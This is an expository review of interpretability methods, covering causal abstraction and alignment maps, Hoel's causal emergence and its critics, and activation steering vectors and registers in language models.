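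The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Only countably many states can arise at a layer, even including those that result from swaps in lower layers, but a coordinate can take uncountably many real values. So φ can map the states so that no two share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole state, which determines the value that the algorithm's variable should have.

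When a researcher swaps one block, the edited list contains a serial number from the source run next to serial numbers from the base run. No unedited state has such a mixed list, so we can still choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. By the third assumption, some state makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm calls for. Because networks are continuous, nearby states give that answer too, so uncountably many states work, and only countably many are already used. The construction sends each possible mixed list to one of the unused states. The spare coordinate stores earlier values so that the same construction works at the next layer.

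A map like this identifies which inputs went into the swap, computes the algorithm's answer itself, and selects a state that makes the network produce that answer. The network might have solved the task in a completely different way. Sutter and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about a network from causal abstraction unless we also assume something about how networks encode information.

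Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights meet the requirement that no layer loses information with probability 1, but only if the computer stores numbers with unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail because some language models can never rank certain tokens first, but such cases seem to be rare. A better reason for doubt is that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Nobody could write out a lookup table for every pair of inputs, and a map trained on limited data might be far from a suitable one.

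### Alignment with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what maps can learn. They used the task with two pairs and a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which solved it with more than 99 percent accuracy. They compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons unchanged, a linear one as in the original DAS, and a flexible nonlinear one, which was a reversible neural network.

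With linear maps, IIA for the natural algorithm fell sharply at the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. This could mean that the network no longer stores the result for each pair separately by then. With the nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so where the variable seems to be located depends on the kind of map.

The next experiment used small networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most flexible map still reached an IIA of more than 80 percent. As training went on, simpler maps reached a similar IIA.

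The same thing happened in language models. In the indirect-object task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tried to align this algorithm with four models from Pythia, an openly available series with checkpoints from throughout training.

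| Pythia model | Learns the task? | IIA with a nonlinear map, untrained | IIA with a nonlinear map, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31M and 70M parameters | no | 100% | lower, but the algorithm can still be aligned |
| 160M and 410M parameters | yes | 100% | near-perfect |

Oddly, alignment worked better before training than after in the two smallest models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the states of such small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder for the map to extract. A perfect IIA for a model with random weights can't be evidence that the model uses the algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since it assumes a network that solves the task. During a swap, the map can supply an answer that the model would not have produced on its own.

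However, an algorithm that copies the first of the four items into its intermediate variable stayed at about 50 percent, or chance level, with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the small network did store the item and that the nonlinear map was too weak to use it. So maps of a practical size can't match every algorithm to the network, but a failure may be due to the limits of the map rather than the network.

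### Ways to restrict the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. Results from the 410M model support this restriction. The model began to solve the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The IIA of linear maps rose along with the model's performance, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. The IIA of linear maps was therefore more informative about whether the model had learned the task.

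But a restriction to linear maps assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace, which may be what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information takes other forms. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A rotation can still isolate the plane that contains a circle, and the researcher can then swap the whole plane. But a linear map would miss a variable that only a curved map can isolate, and the researcher might wrongly report that the network doesn't have it. Linear maps can also lead to the opposite error, where the researcher reports a variable that the network doesn't have. Some linear maps reached an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had partly learned the task.

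Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The proof relies on an extreme kind of overfitting, and overfitted maps should fail on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on an entirely different set, IIA on the new names was low. In their main experiments the maps did generalize to held-out examples, so an ordinary split between training and test data would not have exposed the problem. The new inputs have to differ in a respect that the algorithm ignores. For example, an algorithm that uses only the order of names should work for any names, so it can be tested on new ones.

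Researchers could also penalize complicated maps. They had the same debate about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn the property by itself. Some measured how well a probe could memorize arbitrary labels and subtracted that from its score. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or counted the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. None of these methods became the accepted solution, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy for alignment maps. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the feature is linear.

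Their experiments also suggest an easy control, which is to train the same kind of map, with the same data, on a copy of the network with random weights. If IIA is as high there, the original result gives no information about what the trained network learned. If IIA is much higher on the trained network, that does not prove the algorithm is right, but it shows that the result depends on something the network acquired in training.

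These measures limit how much the map can contribute. They matter most for a vague label like "sycophancy", where nobody has a formula for τ and someone could use a flexible map to find coordinates that behave as required.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even when the map is simple and fixed in advance, more than one explanation can fit the network. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of a network.

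In a made-up example, three neurons each store one bit, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the rest of the network outputs whether the number of 1s is odd. One algorithm that could describe this network first checks whether b₁ and b₂ differ, then combines the result with b₃. A second algorithm first checks whether b₂ and b₃ differ, then combines the result with b₁. We test the first algorithm by copying b₁ and b₂ together from another input, and the second by copying b₂ and b₃ together. Both algorithms predict the network's answer after every swap, so both have an IIA of 100 percent, with no alignment map beyond the neurons themselves. But the three neurons don't store the result of either check, and the later layers may just add up the bits.

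"b₁ and b₂ differ" is a good causal variable for the answer. It has two realizers, 01 and 10, and with b₃ held fixed they always lead to the same answer, so it meets the abstract invariance condition. The same is true of "b₂ and b₃ differ". But interchange interventions can settle whether a grouping has a determinate effect while leaving open whether the network computes that grouping on the way to its answer, so it would be wrong to infer that the network performs one of these checks as a step. Knowing the effect may be enough for someone who wants to control the answer. Someone who wants to know how the network will behave after further training, or with different later layers, also needs to know whether it computes the grouping.

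## Causal emergence and the case for aggregate causes

So far, a grouped variable could at best predict an outcome as well as its realizers do. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that some groupings do better, because a coarse description of a system can carry more causal information than the most detailed one. He introduced this idea, which he calls causal emergence, in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. If they are right, researchers could score every way of grouping a system's states and treat the highest-scoring groupings as its causal variables.

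### Effective information

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, applies the theory to systems that move between a finite number of states, one step at a time. Someone sets such a system to each of its n states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the two, meaning the number of bits that the first state provides about the second. If H stands for entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits, then

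EI = H(average of the next-state distributions) − average of H(each next-state distribution).

The first term is large when different states lead to different outcomes, and the second is small when each state has a predictable outcome. A light switch that always works has an EI of 1 bit, and a dial with 256 settings that produce 256 levels of brightness has an EI of 8 bits.

EI can't exceed log₂ n, so dividing by log₂ n gives a number between 0 and 1, which Hoel calls effectiveness. It is the difference between two quantities:

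determinism = 1 − (average of H(each next-state distribution)) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(average of the next-state distributions) / log₂ n

Noise lowers determinism. Degeneracy rises when many states lead to the same state, because the earlier state is then harder to infer from the later one. EI is log₂ n × effectiveness, where n is the number of states and effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy. A coarser description has fewer states, which lowers log₂ n, but its EI can still be higher if effectiveness rises enough.

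### The eight-state chain

In Hoel's main example, a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven with equal probability. If it is in state 8, it stays there.

For each of the first seven states, the entropy of the next state is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. For state 8 it is 0, so the average is about 2.46. If someone starts the system in each state equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. EI is therefore 3 − 2.46, or about 0.54 bits. (Hoel gives 0.55.)

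We can group states 1 to 7 as A and leave state 8 alone as B. Hoel defines setting a group as setting each of its members equally often and averaging the results. Each group always leads to itself. Setting the two groups equally often therefore gives the coarse description an EI of 1 bit, almost twice that of the detailed one.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a critic of the theory, uses a slightly different chain in his 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. In this chain, the first seven states all lead to state 1 and state 8 again stays put, which gives the same EI for the opposite reason.

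| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel's chain, eight states | 0.18 | 0 | 0.54 bits |
| Aaronson's chain, eight states | 1 | 0.82 | 0.54 bits |
| Either chain, two groups | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

Grouping removes noise in the first chain and degeneracy in the second. Even a fully deterministic system can be degenerate, so it too can show causal emergence. In Hoel's example, grouping raises the EI of a network of six logic gates from 2.43 to 3 bits.

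The members of a group don't have to behave identically. In another of Hoel's chains, the first seven states all have different next-state distributions, yet grouping them raises EI from 0.81 to 1 bit. None of the seven ever leads to state 8, so their differences don't affect which group comes next. The current group fully determines the next group.

Hoel explains the gain by comparing a causal system to a noisy communication channel. Suppose three states shuffle among themselves at random and a fourth stays put. A sender who uses the four states as separate signals tries to send 2 bits per step, but only 0.81 bits get through. Treating the first three states as a single signal lets the sender transmit 1 bit per step without errors. On this view, a good macro-variable works like an error-correcting code.

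### Averaging over realizers

Frederick Eberhardt, who helped develop causal feature learning, and Lin Lin Lee make three objections to the theory in *Causal Emergence* (2022): it allows macro-variables whose manipulation is highly ambiguous, its results depend on the order in which someone simplifies the system, and it relies on a uniform distribution unrelated to the system.

The first objection is to Hoel's definition of setting a group. Averaging over the members always produces a single answer, so a manipulation never looks ambiguous, even when it is. For example, suppose state 7 in the eight-state chain now jumps to state 8 half the time and otherwise moves to one of the first seven states at random, while everything else stays the same.

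If we set each of the eight states equally often, the next state is state 8 with probability 0.1875 and each of the others with probability about 0.116. This distribution has an entropy of about 2.98 bits, and the average entropy for a single starting state is about 2.41 bits, so EI, the difference, is about 0.57 bits. In the two-group description, A leads to B with probability 1/14, the average of six zeros and one 1/2. EI for this description is higher, about 0.81 bits, so the grouping is causally emergent by Hoel's criterion.

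Setting the system to A leads to state 8 with probability 0 if one of the first six states realizes A, and with probability 0.5 if state 7 does. The average, 1/14, isn't correct for any of the seven states. Giving state 7 its own group fixes this and yields the causal partition, but it lowers effective information (EI).

| Grouping of the altered chain | Are its effects determinate? | EI |
|---|---|---|
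| eight separate states | yes | 0.57 bits |
| states 1–6, state 7, state 8 | yes | 0.67 bits |
| states 1–7, state 8 | no | 0.81 bits |

Someone who chose the grouping with the highest EI would therefore choose the ambiguous one.

A referee whose report appears with Eberhardt and Lee's article doubted that this would be a common problem. The referee argued that if HDL and LDL have opposite effects, combining them should reduce the causal information, so a search for the highest EI would keep them separate. This is true of the first cholesterol example from Spirtes and Scheines. For heart disease, the four combinations of HDL and LDL have an EI of about 0.21 bits, while total cholesterol has only about 0.01 bits. But in the altered chain, only one realizer in seven is different, so merging it with the others lowers EI only slightly, and having fewer states to tell apart raises EI by more than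 that.

Another referee explained why averaging over versions of a cause is a problem, even though many other averages are harmless. A drug trial averages over patients who respond differently, and the result is still the effect of the drug. But when the average is over versions of the cause, anyone who learns which version an experimenter used can predict the outcome better.

### Grouping first or last

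The second objection is that abstracting and marginalizing don't commute. Abstracting means grouping states, and marginalizing here means skipping intermediate times, for example by recording the system only at every second step. The resulting model can differ depending on whether we group the states before or after working out how the system changes over two steps, though ideally it would be the same.

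Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 always leads back to itself. If we group states 1 and 2, the chance of leaving the group in one step is 1/2, so the grouped model gives a 3/4 chance of having left after two steps. But the system has always left by then. The grouped model can't represent that a system still in the group after one step must be in state 2.

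Hoel's theory wouldn't favor that grouping, because it lowers EI, but the problem also affects groupings that raise EI. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) discusses a three-state chain that an earlier critic had used against Hoel. State 1 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, state 2 leads to them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and state 3 leads only to itself. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises EI slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68 bits. The chance of reaching state 3 from the group within two steps is 0.2775 if we group the states before calculating the two steps, and 0.275 if we group them afterward. The difference is small, but it means the grouped model depends on how often someone records the system.

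A grouping can pass this test and still be ambiguous. In the altered eight-state chain, both orders give the same result because a system that stays in group A is always equally likely to be in any of its seven states at the next step.

### The choice of distribution

Aaronson's criticism is close to Eberhardt and Lee's third objection. Setting each of the eight states equally often puts the system in group A seven times out of eight, but setting the two groups equally often puts it there half the time. The two EI values therefore come from different experiments, and Aaronson regards the gain in EI as an artifact of normalization.

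In Hoel's original chain, the gain disappears if both descriptions use the same experiment. Setting each state equally often gives 0.54 bits for both descriptions. Setting state 8 half the time and dividing the other half among the first seven states gives 1 bit for both. The group description can't give more information than the state description, because the exact state determines the group.

Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, replies that Aaronson's comparison would make it impossible to study a macro-variable separately from its microscopic details. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we flip it up and down equally often, without weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that realize it. Setting every option equally often also resembles a randomized trial and keeps the score from depending on how often each state occurs. The survey *Emergence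 and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) defends the uniform distribution for a similar reason, since it makes EI depend only on the system's mechanism.

Hoel also suggests in the 2016 paper that natural interventions on some systems may match a uniform distribution over groups. Aaronson replies that they could equally well match many other distributions.

The light switch example is a good reason to give "up" and "down" equal weight when we study the switch, but it doesn't justify subtracting the EI of one experiment from the EI of another and calling the difference extra causal information. When someone reports that a macro-variable has an EI of 1 bit, the intervention distribution is part of the result. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* makes this distribution more explicit. To handle the ambiguous manipulations that Spirtes and Scheines described, it requires the user to specify how likely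 each low-level intervention is, so others can see and dispute that choice.

Hoel's theory also allows a modeler to leave out states. In one eight-state chain, six states are equally likely to lead to any of the eight, and the other two always lead back to themselves. EI is 0.63 bits for a model of all eight states but 1 bit for a model of only the two stable ones. A modeler could hide the ambiguity of the sycophancy score S in the same way, by leaving out S = 1.

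### Better explanations or extra causal power

Even if the effective information (EI) calculations are correct, they may not measure an additional kind of causation. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that EI measures how reliably someone can predict the result of an arbitrary intervention. Grouping raises EI because we treat several unpredictable outcomes as equivalent. This changes only our description of the system, so on this view the emergence is explanatory, not metaphysical.

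Part of the argument is that any intervention on a macro-variable is also an intervention on its micro-variables. If the macro-level had causal power of its own, the same intervention would have to make some matching difference at the micro-level. This is a reason to doubt that macro-variables contribute anything beyond what their realizers do. It isn't a reason to deny that they are causes, because Woodward's amended conditions already permit interventions that work through a realizer.

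Dewhurst still thinks the theory is valuable and connects it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern". Roughly, a pattern is real if describing a system with it is more efficient than listing every detail, and if it supports predictions. Whether a pattern meets this standard is objective, though which patterns we look for may depend on our interests.

Hoel accepts that fixing the micro-level fixes everything above it, and the primer says the theory is compatible with physicalism. The remaining disagreement is about causation. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone who knew the exact positions of all the particles in the room could predict the reading, but only the temperature was necessary for it, since many other arrangements of particles would have produced the same reading. Like the point about the pigeon and the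 red target, this is a good argument for citing the temperature in an explanation. Aaronson also accepts that kind of higher-level causation, and objects only to the idea that it poses a problem for reductionism.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

*Causal Emergence 2.0* acknowledges the criticism of the uniform distribution and replaces EI. The new theory starts from sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect doesn't occur without it. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation (2022)*, Renzo Comolatti and Hoel had argued that more than a dozen measures of causation, from several fields, combine these two ideas, and that causal emergence appears across them.

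Determinism generalizes sufficiency, and specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy, generalizes necessity. The new score is

CP = determinism + specificity − 1,

where CP stands for "causal primitives". This is the same quantity as effectiveness, or EI divided by log₂ n, so the theory drops the reward for having many states.

As a result, the newer version finds causal emergence where the first found none. Suppose that four states shuffle at random among themselves and four others do the same. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so the first version finds no emergence. CP rises from 1/3 to 1, but only because we divide that one bit by 3 for the states and by 1 for the groups. Hoel regards this as macroscale causation that the first version missed, but both descriptions carry the same information. Each state in the current group has a 1/4 chance of coming next, while the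 next group is certain. That is a real advantage for someone who only cares about the group, and it exists because the group is easier to predict than the state.

The second version also drops the idea that only one scale matters. A researcher follows a path from the finest description to coarser ones and records how much CP rises at each step. In one example, CP starts at 0.66 and reaches 1 once all four identical states are in one group, and further merging adds nothing. Hoel calls a system complex if these gains are spread over many scales. Hoel (2026) published the theory as *Quantifying emergent complexity* in *Patterns*.

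According to Hoel, causal emergence no longer depends on a uniform distribution and can occur even if the distribution over groups comes directly from the distribution over states, as Aaronson demanded. This is correct for CP, because the CP score can rise even when the information doesn't. This result answers the objection that emergence exists only because of a mismatch between the two distributions.

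### Whether the ambiguity objection still applies

The new score by itself does not rule out ambiguous groupings. In the altered chain, CP is 0.19 for the eight states, 0.42 for the determinate grouping that separates state 7, and 0.81 for the ambiguous grouping.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, however, Hoel also checks that a grouping accurately describes the system's behavior before scoring it. The test starts a simulated random walker in each state, follows it for five steps, and compares the detailed and grouped predictions. Any difference disqualifies the grouping. In the altered chain, a walker that starts in state 7 has a 0.5 chance of reaching state 8 on the first step, but the grouped model gives it a 1/14 chance, so the grouping fails. If the walkers started in random states within group A instead, the two predictions would agree at every step and the ambiguous grouping would pass.

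A grouping that passes the strict test has determinate effects on which group comes next, so the filter answers the first objection. It also answers the second, because the grouped model then gives the correct probabilities over several steps. The guarantee against ambiguity comes entirely from the filter, not the score, though Hoel is right that consistency alone doesn't show that a scale adds anything.

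Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, then removed the filter and extended the theory from a single path to every possible grouping, of which an eight-state system has 4,140. A grouping counts as contributing to the system's causal workings if its CP is higher than that of every finer grouping beneath it. They say checking for consistency didn't change their results significantly, but they don't show the data. They also say the new theory avoids earlier mathematical criticisms, such as Eberhardt and Lee's.

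This isn't true of the ambiguity objection. If we again average the realizers equally, the ambiguous grouping of the altered chain has a CP of 0.81. No finer version of it can score above 0.63, because its states carry at most 1 bit about what happens next, and 1 bit divided by log₂ 3 is 0.63. Jansma and Hoel's procedure would therefore include the ambiguous grouping among the contributing scales.

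Many of their examples don't have this problem. They show how to build a system in which only one grouping contributes, for instance by arranging states in separate cycles. From each state, the system stays put with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state in the cycle with probability 0.8. If each cycle forms a group, every state leads to a state in its own group, so the effects are determinate and CP is 1. But CP doesn't reliably distinguish groupings like this from ambiguous ones.

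Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, treat the two questions separately. On their definition, emergence requires a grouping to be admissible and to improve some chosen property. Researchers in each field decide what counts as admissible and which property to use, so a claim of emergence is relative to both choices. For controlling a system, a sensible condition for admissibility would be that the grouping has determinate effects.

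### Applying the theory to neural networks

Hoel suggests using the second theory in AI interpretability to study how causation in a deep network is spread across scales. As a precedent, *Causal Emergence 2.0* cites a 2020 study by Scythia Marrow, Eric Michaud and Hoel, which it describes as showing that EI in artificial neural networks changes as they learn. Such a change doesn't show that any particular group of activations is a good causal variable. Showing that would require comparing groupings and checking their realizers.

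The theory would be much harder to apply to a language model than to a small chain. The main examples in *Causal Emergence 2.0* have eight states, and the networks that Jansma and Hoel analyze have only 40, even with a shortcut that avoids scoring every grouping. Activations are also continuous, and no uniform distribution exists over an unlimited range of numbers. A researcher would have to limit the range, and most of the states within it might never occur when the model processes real text.

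Causal emergence also depends on the choice of outcome. Suppose that no layer loses information about the input, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem assumes. Over a finite set of prompts, each state of one layer then leads to exactly one state of the next layer, and no two states lead to the same next state. Determinism is therefore 1 and degeneracy is 0, so no grouping could improve on the full description. Causal emergence could appear only if the researcher added noise or chose a coarser outcome, such as whether the answer is wrong.

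### High scores and rare realizers

A high EI or CP means that when we set each group by averaging over its members, we can predict much of what happens next from the group. This is useful for forecasting if the members occur in the proportions used in the average. A high score doesn't limit how much any one member's effect can differ from that average.

A group's average effect can differ greatly from the effect of one of its states. Suppose that group A has 1,000 states, of which 999 always lead back to A and one always leads to B, while B always leads to B. The average chance of moving from A to B is 0.001, and the grouping scores about 0.99 out of a possible 1 on both measures. Yet setting the system to A by putting it in the exceptional state always leads to B. If B is a dangerous behavior, that state matters most, and someone who edits a network directly might produce it far more often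 than ordinary use does.

Aaronson's demand for a single distribution suggests a better use of the same mathematics, which is to choose an outcome, give every state some weight, and use those weights for both the grouped and ungrouped descriptions. Grouping then can't increase the information about the outcome, and it loses none exactly when all the states in each group have the same effect on that outcome. In Hoel's original chain, the loss is zero. In the altered chain, grouping reduces the information about whether state 8 comes next from 0.57 to 0.37 bits, entirely because of state 7.

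This loss is still an average. With equal weight on every state, the single exception among 1,000 adds only about 0.01 bits, which a researcher could easily mistake for sampling error. Anyone relying on the grouping for control should also report the largest difference in effect between any two of its realizers, which in that example is 1.

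## What an edit to activations sets

Researchers who steer a language model usually add a fixed vector to whatever internal state the prompt has produced, so the same edit leads to a different state on every prompt. Adding αv shifts the reading h · v by the same amount each time, but it doesn't set the reading to a particular value. It also shifts the reading along every other direction that isn't perpendicular to v. Someone who adds a "formality" vector and gets more formal replies has therefore changed many macro-variables at once, and the replies alone don't show which of them the later layers responded to.

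### How researchers build a steering vector

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, use a typical method. For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. The researchers apply each pair to 100 questions, record the residual stream during both replies, and subtract one recording from the other. This gives 500 difference vectors at each layer, and v is their average. They then run up to 50 trials per trait to choose a layer and a strength α, with another model scoring the steered replies. Because they select the combination that best produces the behavior, the final edit should be expected to produce it.

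Robertson and colleagues found that, for some traits, the direction of the 500 differences rotates from one question to the next, so their average represents them poorly. Traits with more rotation took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and reached lower best scores (−0.46).

A simple statistic can indicate in advance whether a vector will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared length of v by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Across six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's answers. In artificial activations that mixed one true direction with many irrelevant ones, the ratio also closely tracked how well v matched the true direction. But this second test included only one true direction. If two traits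 always appear together in the contrasting examples, they can separate the groups as cleanly as one would, and v will point along a mixture of the two.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that works well may be one of many that would have worked equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, base their argument on the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each activation. For a small edit, the outputs o are approximately

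o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

The null space of J contains every direction n for which Jn = 0. Since J(v + n) = Jv, adding n to v does not change the observed outputs. If the null space has at least one dimension, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v, so observing the outputs cannot identify v as the right one.

Suppose the internal state has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the only output is h₁ + h₂. Adding the vector (1, 0) to the state raises the output by 1. The direction (1, −1) is in the null space because adding it leaves the sum unchanged. Subtracting it from (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which also raises the output by 1 even though it is perpendicular to (1, 0). Similarly, in the toy sycophancy model, switching on a has the same effect as switching on p if the only output is the reply's length.

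The argument is first-order, so it holds exactly only when the outputs change in proportion to the edit. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂² and the state starts at (0, 0). The direction (0, 1) is in the null space there, so the argument implies that edits along (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equivalent. At a strength of 0.1, the outputs are nearly the same, 0.1 and 0.11. At a strength of 3, they are 3 and 12. The Jacobian also varies with the prompt, so a direction that does nothing in one conversation may matter in another. A model has many more possible tokens than entries in its residual stream, so its exact null space may contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead rely on evidence that many directions have almost no effect.

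They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Classifiers scored the replies under v and under v plus a random perpendicular vector. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in scores was between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, below their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible difference. They also compared v with the direction along which the activations varied most. The two vectors were often close to perpendicular, and for sentiment in Llama they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet the scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

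These experiments support a weaker conclusion than the theorem. A random perpendicular vector need not be in the null space, and the model's next-token scores suggest that these vectors weren't. Adding one as long as v changed those scores 54 to 105 percent as much as v itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the scores even more. But that replacement moves the state about 1.4 times as far, which is enough to explain the ratios they report for Qwen, though not all of those for Llama. So the vectors are hard to distinguish by a coarse rating of formality or truthfulness, but they aren't interchangeable inside the model. That is still a problem for anyone whose only evidence for what a vector means is such a rating.

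### A register that the model computes with

A researcher can find out what an edit has set by looking at what the model does next with the edited value. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a task in which the right next step is always known. The model reads a sequence of moves and tracks a state made up of a position on a two-by-two grid and a hidden bit. The position depends only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order. Two sets of rules, taken from the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈, update the hidden bit differently. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move.

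They then edited the residual stream at the token where the model had just written the current hidden bit. If s is the current state, s′ the same state with the hidden bit flipped, and μ the average activation for a state, the edit is

h′ = h + Π(μ(s′) − μ(s)),

where Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen 16-dimensional subspace. The written text stays the same, so the model sees one value on the page and has another in its activations.

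After the edit, the model applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80 percent of cases under the Q₈ rules and 91 percent under D₈. The same kind of edit in random subspaces, or in the space perpendicular to the chosen one, had this effect in about 2 percent of cases. A model unaffected by the edit would score near zero, not 50 percent, because the test includes only cases where the original and flipped bits lead to different next bits. Shih and colleagues call the edited subspace a register, after the small memory cells in a processor.

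An edit could produce these results by pushing the model toward a particular next bit, without changing any stored value. Two controls test for this. One, the move-swap control, keeps the edited state fixed and changes the move that follows. An edit that only supplied an answer would have given the same next bit for both moves. But the model's prediction matched the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈.

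The conflicting-continuation control tests whether an activation copied from another sequence brings that sequence's next answer with it. The researchers copied in an activation from a real occurrence of the flipped state, choosing cases where the source sequence's next bit was wrong for the current move. The model gave the answer that fit the current move in 80 percent of cases for Q₈ and 90 percent for D₈, and the source sequence's answer in the rest. A single copied activation worked as well as the constructed average. Two quite different realizers of the same bit therefore had the same effect, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that the effect is determinate.

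Training on the written states seems to have created the register. Two comparison models, one without fine-tuning and one trained on the same sequences with only the final states, stayed at chance on the main test. A probe could read the current hidden bit perfectly from all three models, because the bit was the token itself. The main test result also held in Mistral-7B, at 93 and 94 percent. When the first model wrote its own trace instead of receiving a correct one, the edit still redirected the next step in 90 percent of cases for D₈ but only 66 percent for Q₈, below the 70 percent success threshold the researchers had set in advance.

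The register needed only one dimension out of 3,584 for Q₈ and two for D₈. For D₈, editing along the direction that explained the most variance had no effect until the edit also included the second direction. A researcher who had tried only the first direction would have concluded that the model had no register for D₈.

### Steering far beyond the natural change

Shih and colleagues then tested whether ordinary steering works the same way. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of a few influential attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. On the Q₈ task, a function vector produced the desired next bit in 64 percent of new cases, not far behind the register edit. But it moved the state about twice as far as the register edit did, and at most 13 percent of the vector's squared length lay in the register's subspace.

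The researchers' main comparison used two language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a word to convert. In a shuffled version, they reassigned the answers among the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by editing the activations at the last token of the shuffled prompt.

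As a reference, they copied in the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer, which restored the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the reference edit's effect, measured by how much the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to that of an alternative.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
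|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Another task's vector, at the same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, at the same length | 18% | −32% |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Copying in the natural activation at that layer and steering at natural size each had almost no effect. Steering therefore didn't work by restoring the model's natural state at that point. In Qwen, its effect also wasn't specific to the task, since a vector made for a different task worked at least as well.

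Two further tests counted against a stored task state. Subtracting the same vector a few layers later removed the effect, until very late in the network. If the later layers had quickly converted the vector into a lasting state, the effect should have remained. When the researchers changed which label stood for the correct answer, the unedited models mostly followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not.

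Shih and colleagues conclude that an edit can be called a change to a variable inside the model only if it changes a state that later computation uses, and that changing an answer is not enough. Suppose an edit makes a model accept a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5. If the edit changed the value the model computes with, the model should also answer 10 when asked for double the result. There is no reason to expect that answer if the edit only made "5" a more likely reply.

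The contrast between the register and steering is less clear than it appears from the numbers. The language tasks have no known update rule, so the researchers couldn't give steering the test that the register passed. They studied one task in each of two models, chosen because steering worked well there. Copying the natural activation at one position leaves the shuffled examples in place at all the earlier positions, where later layers can read them again. The function vectors came from attention heads in later layers than the ones where the researchers added them, which may partly explain why they looked so unlike anything the model produces there. A natural task state could still exist at another position or layer, or across several.

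### The dispute over subspace patching

The worry that an edit can succeed by a route the model doesn't normally use goes back at least to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). The paper studies subspace patching, which copies the activations' value along one direction from one run into another. Its smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second could have an effect but is always 0, so the output varies only with the third.

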